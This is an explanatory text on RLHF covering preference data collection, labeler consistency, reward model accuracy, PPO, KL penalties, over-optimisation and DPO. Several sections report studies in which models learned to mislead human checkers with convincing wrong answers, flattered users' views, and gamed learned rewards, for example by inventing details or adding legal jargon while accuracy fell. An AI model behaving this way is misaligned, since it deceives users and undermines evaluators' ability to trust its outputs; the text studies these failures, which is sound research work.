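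Wide gaps are easier to learn from a few examples. But as *N* grows, nearly every pair contains one of the best answers, and the reward model is trained on few comparisons between middling ones. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large *N* when labels are scarce and a small *N* when they are plentiful.

They tested this on real prompts with an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as the judge. Training on 2,048 pairs with *N* = 16 gave about the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with *N* = 2. The larger *N* needed a quarter as many labels but twice as many answers.

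This is less of an advantage when people do the judging. A knockout tournament among 16 answers takes 15 comparisons over four rounds, not the four comparisons implied by the researchers' estimate of about log₂ *N*. Finding 2,048 winners this way would take 30,720 comparisons, while the smaller *N* would need only 8,192. The researchers point out that a large *N* makes more sense for images, where people can take in many options at a glance.

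Their advice about which answers to include may be more useful to people who collect human comparisons. In a test on safety, the reward model became more accurate when the pool included more low-scoring answers, and much less accurate when it included more high-scoring ones. If nearly all the answers are good, a reward model has few examples from which to learn to tell acceptable answers from harmful ones.

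### How accurate a reward model can be

In OpenAI's test with five groups of labelers, the reward models predicted the preferred response correctly 72.4 percent of the time for labelers whose choices they had trained on, and 69.6 percent of the time for the others. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

These figures show that the reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have, since OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. No reward model could have scored 100 percent, because when two labelers disagree about a pair, any prediction is wrong for one of them.

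A perfect reward model could exceed the rate of agreement between labelers by always predicting the more popular answer. Its maximum accuracy depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If 84 percent of labelers prefer the more popular answer in every pair, the limit is 84 percent. If labelers are unanimous on 45 percent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit is about 73 percent. For that rate of agreement, the true limit lies between these two extremes. OpenAI's reward models could therefore have been anywhere from almost at the limit to about 11 points below it. Where they fell in that range can't be determined from the data, since most pairs had only one label.

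With several labels per pair, researchers can estimate the practical limit on a model's accuracy. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, five people judged each pair, and a randomly chosen judge agreed with the majority about 74 percent of the time. The researchers put the limit for a model at around 77 percent and warn that a score above 78 percent probably means the test data has leaked into training.

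### A newer dataset from specialists

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, is one of the largest recent public collections of human comparisons. It has 40,476 samples covering 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages other than English. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions labeled the samples. They needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge other languages. They could search the web but not use a language model, and they had to explain each choice in a sentence or two.

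The prompts came from users' conversations with ChatGPT, and 17 models wrote the answers. Many samples included earlier turns of a conversation, but annotators judged only the last reply. Three to five annotators judged each sample on a six-step scale that didn't allow ties.

The researchers report very high agreement, 0.89 where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But they calculated this after keeping only the three closest judgments for each sample and removing samples where even those were far apart. Similar filtering had raised agreement on the previous version of the dataset from 0.49 to 0.84. Such filtering removes careless mistakes, but also prompts on which careful people disagree.

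NVIDIA trained separate reward models on the English and multilingual samples and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which both check whether a model prefers correct answers to incorrect ones. The researchers then used each reward model to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had started with a score of 62.4 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with a model as judge:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Llama's Arena Hard score after training |
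|---|---|---|---|
| English samples | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| Multilingual samples | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| NVIDIA's earlier reward model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

The best result on each test was about 10 points higher than the previous record. Roughly half of that gain came from the new data. The same Llama model trained on the previous version of the dataset scored 77.3 percent on RM-Bench and 68.6 percent on JudgeBench, about 5 points below the new results.

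More human data didn't always help. A reward model trained on all the samples together did worse than the English one on both tests. A reward model trained only on code did poorly on coding questions, probably because the annotators also rewarded clear comments and good style, while the tests measured only whether the code was correct. If so, the low score may reflect the test's narrow criterion more than the quality of the annotators' judgments.

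The table also shows that the most accurate reward model isn't always the best one to train with. The multilingual model had the highest score on RM-Bench but improved Llama the least. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each training run also used the prompts from its own reward model's data.

Malik and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more controlled experiment. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of 17 reward models. Very inaccurate reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 percent on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25 percent, worked about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse because they had started from a different model than the one being trained or had learned from different kinds of prompts.

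None of the 17 models that wrote answers for HelpSteer3 was a Llama model, yet its English reward model greatly improved Llama. That reward model had started from the same version of Llama. This suggests that on-policy training depends partly on the model that the reward model started from.

Answer length also affected one HelpSteer3 reward model more than the other. When both answers were short, each model scored the correct one higher about 85 percent of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the multilingual model's accuracy fell to 78 percent and the English model's to 60 percent.

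## Checking what the comparisons measure

A reward model's accuracy measures how well it predicts labelers' choices, but not whether those choices reflect anything the labelers want. RLHF assumes that a labeler has a preference between two answers, that the task reveals it, and that combining many judgments cancels the errors. Researchers have mostly debated the last assumption, usually by asking what to do when people disagree. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the other two need checking first, because no method of combining judgments can recover a preference that nobody had.

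The argument draws on sixty years of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who were asked the same political question months apart often gave largely unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

### Four kinds of judgment

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labelers' responses into four kinds, with examples from the PRISM ratings:

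- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no real preference. One participant rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A participant gave the same neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.
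- A measurement artifact reflects a problem with the task or how someone did it. One participant gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt, and the 47 suggests that they hadn't read it.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across different wordings, though it may not be fully settled.

The researchers would discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people are constructing preferences, and fix the task where it produces artifacts. They would train on genuine preferences, even when they conflict.

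Consistency tests help tell these apart. Repeating an item later can expose non-attitudes, and rewording it can expose constructed preferences. Swapping the order of two answers can catch people who click without reading carefully. Comparing someone's judgments on related items shows whether they hold a coherent position.

If one labeler always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, none of these tests would detect the difference, because both labelers would look consistent. Finding it requires interviews, or a comparison of how different groups respond to the same items.

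### How consistent people are

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person scored an identical prompt and reply at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 35 points. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These proportions describe only cases selected because they were inconsistent. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a reason to care about the content. They attributed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges to non-attitudes. But PRISM participants saw several replies to their opening message, and they might reasonably have scored a plain greeting lower when it appeared beside a warmer one.

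It is harder to say how common inconsistency is, because the paper reports two different rates for nearly identical PRISM prompts at the same similarity threshold, 19.9 percent in its main text and 54.9 percent in an appendix.

The researchers tested the effect of rewording requests with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words. For two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 5 percent of people gave scores more than 30 points apart. The share was 22 percent for questions about reverse-engineering an app and 24 percent for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, where one person scored one request 100 and the other 0.

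Ghafouri and colleagues concede that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. This matters for InstructGPT because its labelers ranked answers. A labeler whose scores drift by 20 points could still reliably prefer a complete list of five career ideas to one that stops after four.

The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are closer to what OpenAI's labelers did. People preferred the same answer again in 74 percent of cases where they had originally called it much better, and in 59 percent where they had called it slightly better. The remaining cases were not all reversals, because people could also switch to "about the same".

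### What happens when inconsistent people are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. The method is a reason to read both figures cautiously.

The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and theme with at least five ratings, they calculated

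$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of their ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts. The researchers then split people at the median. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average.

The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, not the effect of filtering. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

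To reach each verdict, the researchers repeatedly drew five people per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't explain how they got 18.6 percent from these counts. If there were 150 prompts, the two counts together would be about 18.6 percent of them, but the 17 changes from removing inconsistent people would be only about 11 percent.

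A more basic problem is that the measure counts careful distinctions within a theme as inconsistency. Two requests about student records had average ratings of 28 and 51, and the researchers expected the second to seem worse. Someone who rated every request in that theme 100 would look perfectly consistent. This flaw could also help explain why the "consistent" group saw more harm.

The experiment shows that the choice of annotators can change safety labels, but it doesn't establish that the people removed lacked real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering them out would improve a reward model. Background, politics and personality barely predicted which annotators were inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen for inconsistency when hiring.

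There is good reason to run the tests even if the reward model has a sophisticated way of handling noise. A reward model can allow for unreliable labelers by estimating an error rate for each, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a single error rate can't distinguish a response with no information from one that is informative only for a particular wording.

### Length and formatting

People can consistently prefer a response for the wrong reason. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. In direct comparisons, the lawyers chose the version intended to be better 66.9 percent of the time. But they could have chosen it 99 percent of the time by always picking the longer version.

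The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker versions to be longer than the better ones. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 judgments on the altered pairs. They had chosen the better version in these pairs 70.3 percent of the time before the change, and 43.7 percent after it.

To estimate the effect of length, suppose it helped the better version before the change exactly as much as it hurt afterwards. If *Q* is the advantage from everything else and *L* is the advantage from length, then

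$$0.5+Q+L=0.703,\qquad 0.5+Q-L=0.437$$

which gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070. At equal lengths, the lawyers would choose the better version about 57 percent of the time, and length would account for about two thirds of its original advantage.

This estimate is uncertain and comes from only 12 people, and rewriting may have changed more than length. A longer legal analysis may also be better because it covers more. Still, the result is a serious reason to suspect that even specialists may favor an answer because it is longer. Lambert suggests in *Beyond “Just Style”* that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people judging quickly.

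The effect isn't always so large. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that length had a modest influence.

Developers can compare answers of similar length, or adjust for length when they train the reward model. But *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some of the best reward models now overcorrect and penalise long answers. Its test used school mathematics problems, which can have both long and short correct solutions.

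Formatting is hard to separate from length, because longer answers often have more headings and lists. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests for bias toward both, using human votes in which people preferred the shorter answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that chooses the longer answer in these cases is probably relying more on appearance than the voters did.

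### Agreement and confident mistakes

Labelers may also reward answers that agree with the person asking. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed about 15,000 human comparisons and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. With other features equal, it raised an answer's chance of being preferred by roughly six percentage points. The flattery from the models in PRISM-X suggests that the problem persists.

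Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that sycophancy reflects human tendencies that developers may not think to cover in their guidelines. Developers can test for it by reversing the user's stated opinion. Suppose a user says that quitting is the only way to regain enthusiasm for their career, and labelers prefer an answer that agrees. They should not also prefer an answer that agrees when the user says that quitting never helps.

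A confident mistake can also win because the labeler doesn't notice it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by giving people between three and ten minutes to check answers. RLHF made the models' answers more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming problems.

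*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were longer and tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria. This correlation doesn't show that judges chose those answers because they sounded confident.

More time, access to sources, and relevant expertise should help labelers check claims. But the lawyers' apparent preference for length suggests that expertise alone isn't enough.

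Correcting one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy roughly unchanged.

The researchers reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. They recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together, on both the trained model's answers and the original test data.

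### When disagreement is information

Suppose labelers have stable preferences and no bias towards length or agreement. Averaging can still mislead if they want different things. Imagine that 60 percent of labelers prefer blunt career advice and 40 percent prefer encouragement, but the second group feels more strongly:

| Group | Share of labelers | Value of blunt advice minus encouragement | Probability of choosing blunt advice |
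|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers blunt advice | 60% | +2 | 0.881 |
| Prefers encouragement | 40% | −4 | 0.018 |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.4 | 0.536 |

Blunt advice wins 53.6 percent of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores it about 0.14 higher than encouragement, even though encouragement has the higher average value. The scores don't reflect this because the second group already chooses encouragement 98 percent of the time, so an even stronger preference could hardly change their choices. If the language model then learns to favour the higher score, it may give everyone blunt advice.

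This assumes that it makes sense to compare the strength of different people's preferences, which is debatable. But even someone who rejects the average as a goal might want to know that 40 percent of people strongly dislike the winning answer.

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. A developer could use it to avoid answers that some people are likely to hate, or to find a compromise, such as candid advice in a kind tone. A group-specific reward model learns a separate score for each group. With it, a system can give different users different answers, but only if it can tell what kind of advice a user wants.

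Neither approach removes the need for consistency tests. Someone who rates a greeting 10 one day and 100 another can look like two people with opposite tastes. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that, in its mathematical setting, a model can't always adapt to new kinds of people from their choices alone. Adding data on how long they take to choose removes this limitation.

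### What response times can add

People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a common psychological model of this process. A person gathers noisy evidence, which drifts towards the answer they prefer at a rate *v*. They choose when the evidence reaches a threshold *b* in either direction. The probability of choosing the preferred answer and the average time taken are

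$$P=\sigma(2bv),\qquad E[T]=\frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

With *b* = 1, setting *v* to 1 and 2 gives the strengths of preference in the table. The first group takes 0.76 units of time on average and the second takes 0.48. The response times show a difference in intensity that is barely visible in the choices.

Echenique and colleagues combine each choice with its response time and generally give quick choices more weight. They prove that, under their assumptions, the estimate approaches the true average preference as data accumulates, even if every labeler is anonymous and makes only one choice. The main version of the method assumes everyone has the same decision threshold, but in practice a cautious person with a strong preference may take as long as a hasty person with a weak one.

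The method was tested on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. It scored about 0.998 on a scale where 1 means that the estimate points in exactly the right direction, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 from choices alone. The improvement is small, and the task is much simpler than comparing two pages of advice, where people spend much of their time reading.

Results with language-model answers are less encouraging. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used response times from 227 crowdworkers to estimate preference strength and found that the times didn't help. The workers had also answered other questions about each pair, which may have obscured how long they spent choosing.

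Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was more useful than response times. Using it raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2 by three percentage points and matched the standard method with about 30 percent fewer pairs. But four judgments per pair cost much more than the single judgment OpenAI usually collected. Response times are worth collecting because recording them costs almost nothing, but there is little evidence yet for relying on them to train language models.

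### A short checking procedure

Developers can build most of these checks into ordinary labeling:

1. Repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each person's items, preferably in another session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but 20 give only a rough estimate. If someone is consistent 68 percent of the time, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, compared with about 9 for 100 repeats.

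2. Swap the order of the answers in half of the repeated pairs. If people change their minds more often in these pairs than in the others, position is affecting their choices.

3. Reword some of the questions without changing their meaning. "Is this response helpful?" could become "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Adding "and complete" would introduce a new criterion and spoil the test. For prompts that state an opinion, include versions with the opposite opinion.

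4. Allow "no preference", with a separate option for "can't judge". In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments. Frequent use of "can't judge" may mean that the instructions are unclear or that the task needs a specialist.

5. Audit length. Record how often the longer answer wins, then have people judge some pairs again after lengthening the weaker answer. Set aside pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, and use them to test whether the reward model does too.

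## Training the model against the reward

In the last stage of InstructGPT's training, the model wrote 256,000 answers to customers' prompts, and the reward model scored them all without help from labelers.

### One training cycle

Each cycle has five steps:

1. The training program draws a prompt, such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career".
2. The current model writes an answer, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
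3. The reward model scores the finished answer.
4. The program subtracts the KL penalty from the score.
5. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO, adjusts the model so that answers with a high net reward become more likely.

When a language model is trained against the reward, it writes the answers it is trained on, so they change as the model changes and can drift away from anything the reward model learned to judge. Because the training answers in supervised fine-tuning are fixed, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against thinking of this stage as supervised fine-tuning with a different loss.

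For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the net reward is

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where *r* is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the current model gives to the whole answer, and π_SFT is the probability that the SFT model gave it before reinforcement learning began. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β sets the size of the penalty, and OpenAI used 0.02.

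The partly trained reward model described earlier gave 1.0 to answer A, with its five specific ideas, and 1.5 to answer B, with five vague ones in polished prose. Suppose the language model has already moved a long way towards B's style:

| Answer | Score | Log of the probability ratio | Penalty | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.5 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If B is 100 tokens long, a value of 40 means that each token has become only about 1.5 times as likely on average. The penalty puts A ahead of B, which happens to correct the reward model's mistake. But the penalty depends only on how far the probabilities have moved, so it would have lowered B's score just as much if B had been the better answer.

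### Keeping each step small

PPO makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer did better than expected, and less likely if it did worse. A net reward of 0.8 is good for a prompt where the model usually gets 0.3 and bad for one where it usually gets 1.2. PPO therefore needs an estimate of the usual reward for each prompt, especially since the reward model's scores aren't comparable between prompts.

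A separate model, the value function, supplies that estimate. It predicts the reward still to come from the prompt and the answer so far. The difference between the outcome and this prediction is called the advantage. If the value function predicted 0.5 for the career prompt and answer A got 0.8, the advantage is 0.3. PPO calculates an advantage for each token, so if the prediction rises sharply once the model has written a specific first idea, the tokens of that idea get much of the credit.

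OpenAI started the value function as a copy of its 6-billion-parameter reward model. This is sensible because a reward model can already score an answer to a prompt, so the copy mainly has to learn to score unfinished answers. The 175-billion-parameter reward models were less stable, so they would have been less suitable.

An advantage calculated from a single answer is a noisy guide, so PPO limits how much the model can gain from acting on it. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. For a token with advantage *A*, PPO maximises

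$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ρ below 0.8 with 0.8 and any above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose the model gave "Ask" a probability of 0.05 and the advantage is positive. Raising the probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.06, after which there is nothing more to gain. With a negative advantage, the incentive to lower it runs out at 0.04.

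The next cycle starts from the new probability, so ten cycles in the same direction could still raise the probability of "Ask" from 0.05 to 0.31. The clip limits how fast the model changes, while the KL penalty discourages it from ending up far from where it started.

InstructGPT's training used 256,000 answers, about eight per prompt, over 500 cycles. Each cycle split 512 answers into eight groups of 64 and updated the model once per group.

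PPO takes a lot of memory because it requires running the model in training, the SFT model, the reward model and the value function. GRPO, a newer algorithm, doesn't use a value function. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues report an argument that fine-tuning language models doesn't require PPO's safeguards against noisy estimates, because the estimates aren't noisy enough.

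### The full objective and what it repaired

When OpenAI trained models on the net reward alone, they got worse at several public tests of language ability. The researchers therefore added a third term, and the name InstructGPT refers to the models trained with it. The full quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

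The last term is the ordinary pretraining objective, which rewards the model for giving a high probability to text *z* from GPT-3's pretraining data. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote. The large γ and small β multiply different quantities, so their sizes can't be compared.

The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples:

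| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Adding pretraining text during reinforcement learning recovered most of the lost performance when the prompt included worked examples, and labelers liked the resulting answers about as much. It helped less without worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the model trained without pretraining text scored 13.1, and InstructGPT, which was trained with it, scored 15.2. The SFT baseline scored 15.8 without any reinforcement learning, which suggests that much of the loss came from learning to imitate demonstrations. Some of the loss may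 not reflect reduced ability, because DROP compares an answer's words with a short reference answer, so a correct but chatty reply would score badly.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a larger KL penalty could preserve old abilities more simply, without pretraining text. They used their smallest model and measured the penalty from the original GPT-3. Even when they raised β to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 didn't fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply.

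Mixing in pretraining text probably preserves GPT-3's abilities better than raising the penalty's weight, β, because the penalty applies only to the model's answers to the training prompts. Only 2.6 percent of customers' prompts asked a question about a supplied text, so a model could stay close to GPT-3 on career advice while getting worse at reading comprehension. The pretraining text covers far more kinds of writing, and the model trains on it directly. A high β also counteracts the reward on every answer. People gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

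More recent experiments suggest that reinforcement learning is less destructive than it seemed. Lambert describes a 2025 test by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to navigate streets using compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8 to 91.8 percent, while SFT cut it to 1.3 percent. In 2026, Shenfeld and colleagues found that how much a model forgets is closely related to how far training moves it from the original model, measured by KL divergence on the new task. Reinforcement learning moved it less than SFT because the model learns from answers it was already fairly likely to give.

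InstructGPT doesn't fit this pattern well. On SQuADv2 with worked examples, the SFT baseline scored 65.9, while the model trained by reinforcement learning without pretraining text scored 52.0. One possible explanation is that a program could check the navigation task, whereas InstructGPT was trained to raise a learned score that could keep rising without the answers getting better.

### The cost in computing power

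A petaflop/s-day is the computation done by a machine running at a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training the SFT model took 4.9, and training InstructGPT took 60, or about 1.6 percent of the compute used for pretraining. Much of InstructGPT's compute came from adding pretraining text, which roughly doubled the training time.

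Labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, so Ouyang and colleagues concluded that work on alignment was a better investment than larger models, at least for their customers. The figures don't include the labelers' wages. They also date from 2022, and Lambert reports that developers have since greatly increased the computing power they use after pretraining, especially for reinforcement learning.

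### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model only approximates what people want, so during training the language model's score can keep rising while its answers get worse. This is called over-optimisation. For example, if the reward model has learned to score specific career advice above vague advice, training might lead the language model to invent workshops and success rates because they score even higher.

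Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in InstructGPT's own setting. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices in 90,000 pairs of answers. They then trained a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the 6-billion-parameter model's score as the "true" one. The true score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

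If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the true score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7.4, and by about 55 the whole gain has gone.

A related formula, *d*(*a* − *bd*), described best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. The researchers based it on experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

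Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training than a smaller one, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. If the errors were independent of quality and followed a normal distribution, true quality would still rise, though by less than the learned score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simpler case of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount, which does no harm because the model still ranks the answers correctly. The damage comes from errors that favour the answers training moves towards. Depending on those errors, quality can also improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then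 recover.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. The finding seems to conflict with the poor ratings people gave to InstructGPT models trained without the penalty. But both results could hold, because a model that writes 256,000 answers in training without the penalty may go far past the point where its true score peaks.

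#### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the largest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. With 10,000 comparisons, log *M* is about 9, so moving much further than that from the starting model adds risk and no benefit. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the possible gain by only about 22 percent.

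The researchers tested the formula on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. The formula accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the best true score, even when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. A formula without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the gain from larger datasets probably came from the wider range of prompts. The researchers only selected or reweighted a fixed model's answers, without training it by reinforcement learning.

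The result applies to comparisons chosen in advance, not to cases where a developer trains the model for a while, collects new judgments of its current outputs, and retrains the reward model. The example of the Pong agents that learned never to score suggests that these later judgments are the most worth paying for.

#### A small KL divergence can mislead

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, its reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50 to 33 percent. By the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. On a larger test of 320 examples, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and four from wrong to right.

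The recorded KL divergence was still below 0.01 at step 45. That is small, even though it is probably an average per token, which adds up over a long answer. Gao and colleagues pointed out that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour, so a low KL divergence isn't proof that nothing has gone wrong.

### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains on comparisons without a separate reward model or new answers from the model. It starts from the same goal as before, maximizing reward minus a KL penalty, but omits the pretraining term.

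At the best possible solution, every answer to a given prompt has the same net reward. If one had more than the others, the model could do better by giving it more probability, which would increase its penalty until the advantage disappeared. So for the ideal model π*, starting model π_start and some constant *c* for each prompt,

$$r(x,y)=c(x)+\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

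The constant cancels when we subtract one answer's score from another's:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

In the career example, B's score was 0.5 higher than A's. With β at 0.02, the two logarithms should end up 0.5/0.02 = 25 apart. They were 30 apart, so the model had gone too far towards B, which is why B's net reward was lower.

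The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores to predict a labeler's choice. DPO therefore puts the right-hand side of the equation into the reward model's loss and trains the language model π directly:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here *y_w* is the answer the labeler preferred and *y_l* is the other one. The labeler preferred A, but the model has moved towards B, so the value inside the brackets is 0.02 × (10 − 40) = −0.6. The loss is 1.04, compared with 0.69 at the start of training, when both logarithms are zero. A DPO update would make A more likely relative to B.

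This is much simpler than PPO. The developer can calculate the starting model's probabilities once and store them, so that only the model being trained has to stay in memory.

### DPO against reinforcement learning

Zeng and colleagues show that DPO is not equivalent to RLHF, although the derivation makes it look that way. Suppose the data contains only the comparison of A with B. DPO can minimize its loss by reducing B's probability to zero, regardless of where that probability goes. Some of it could go to a third answer that nobody has judged, even one that the starting model would never have written. In RLHF, the KL penalty on such an answer would be infinite.

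In practice, DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers that of the rejected one more. Lambert notes that the lost probability may go to behaviour the training data doesn't cover, though the practical effect of this shift is unclear.

DPO is also prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also describes how the win rates of DPO-type models, as judged by GPT-4, change with KL divergence. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds over-optimisation in RLHF, in DPO and in choosing among finished answers.

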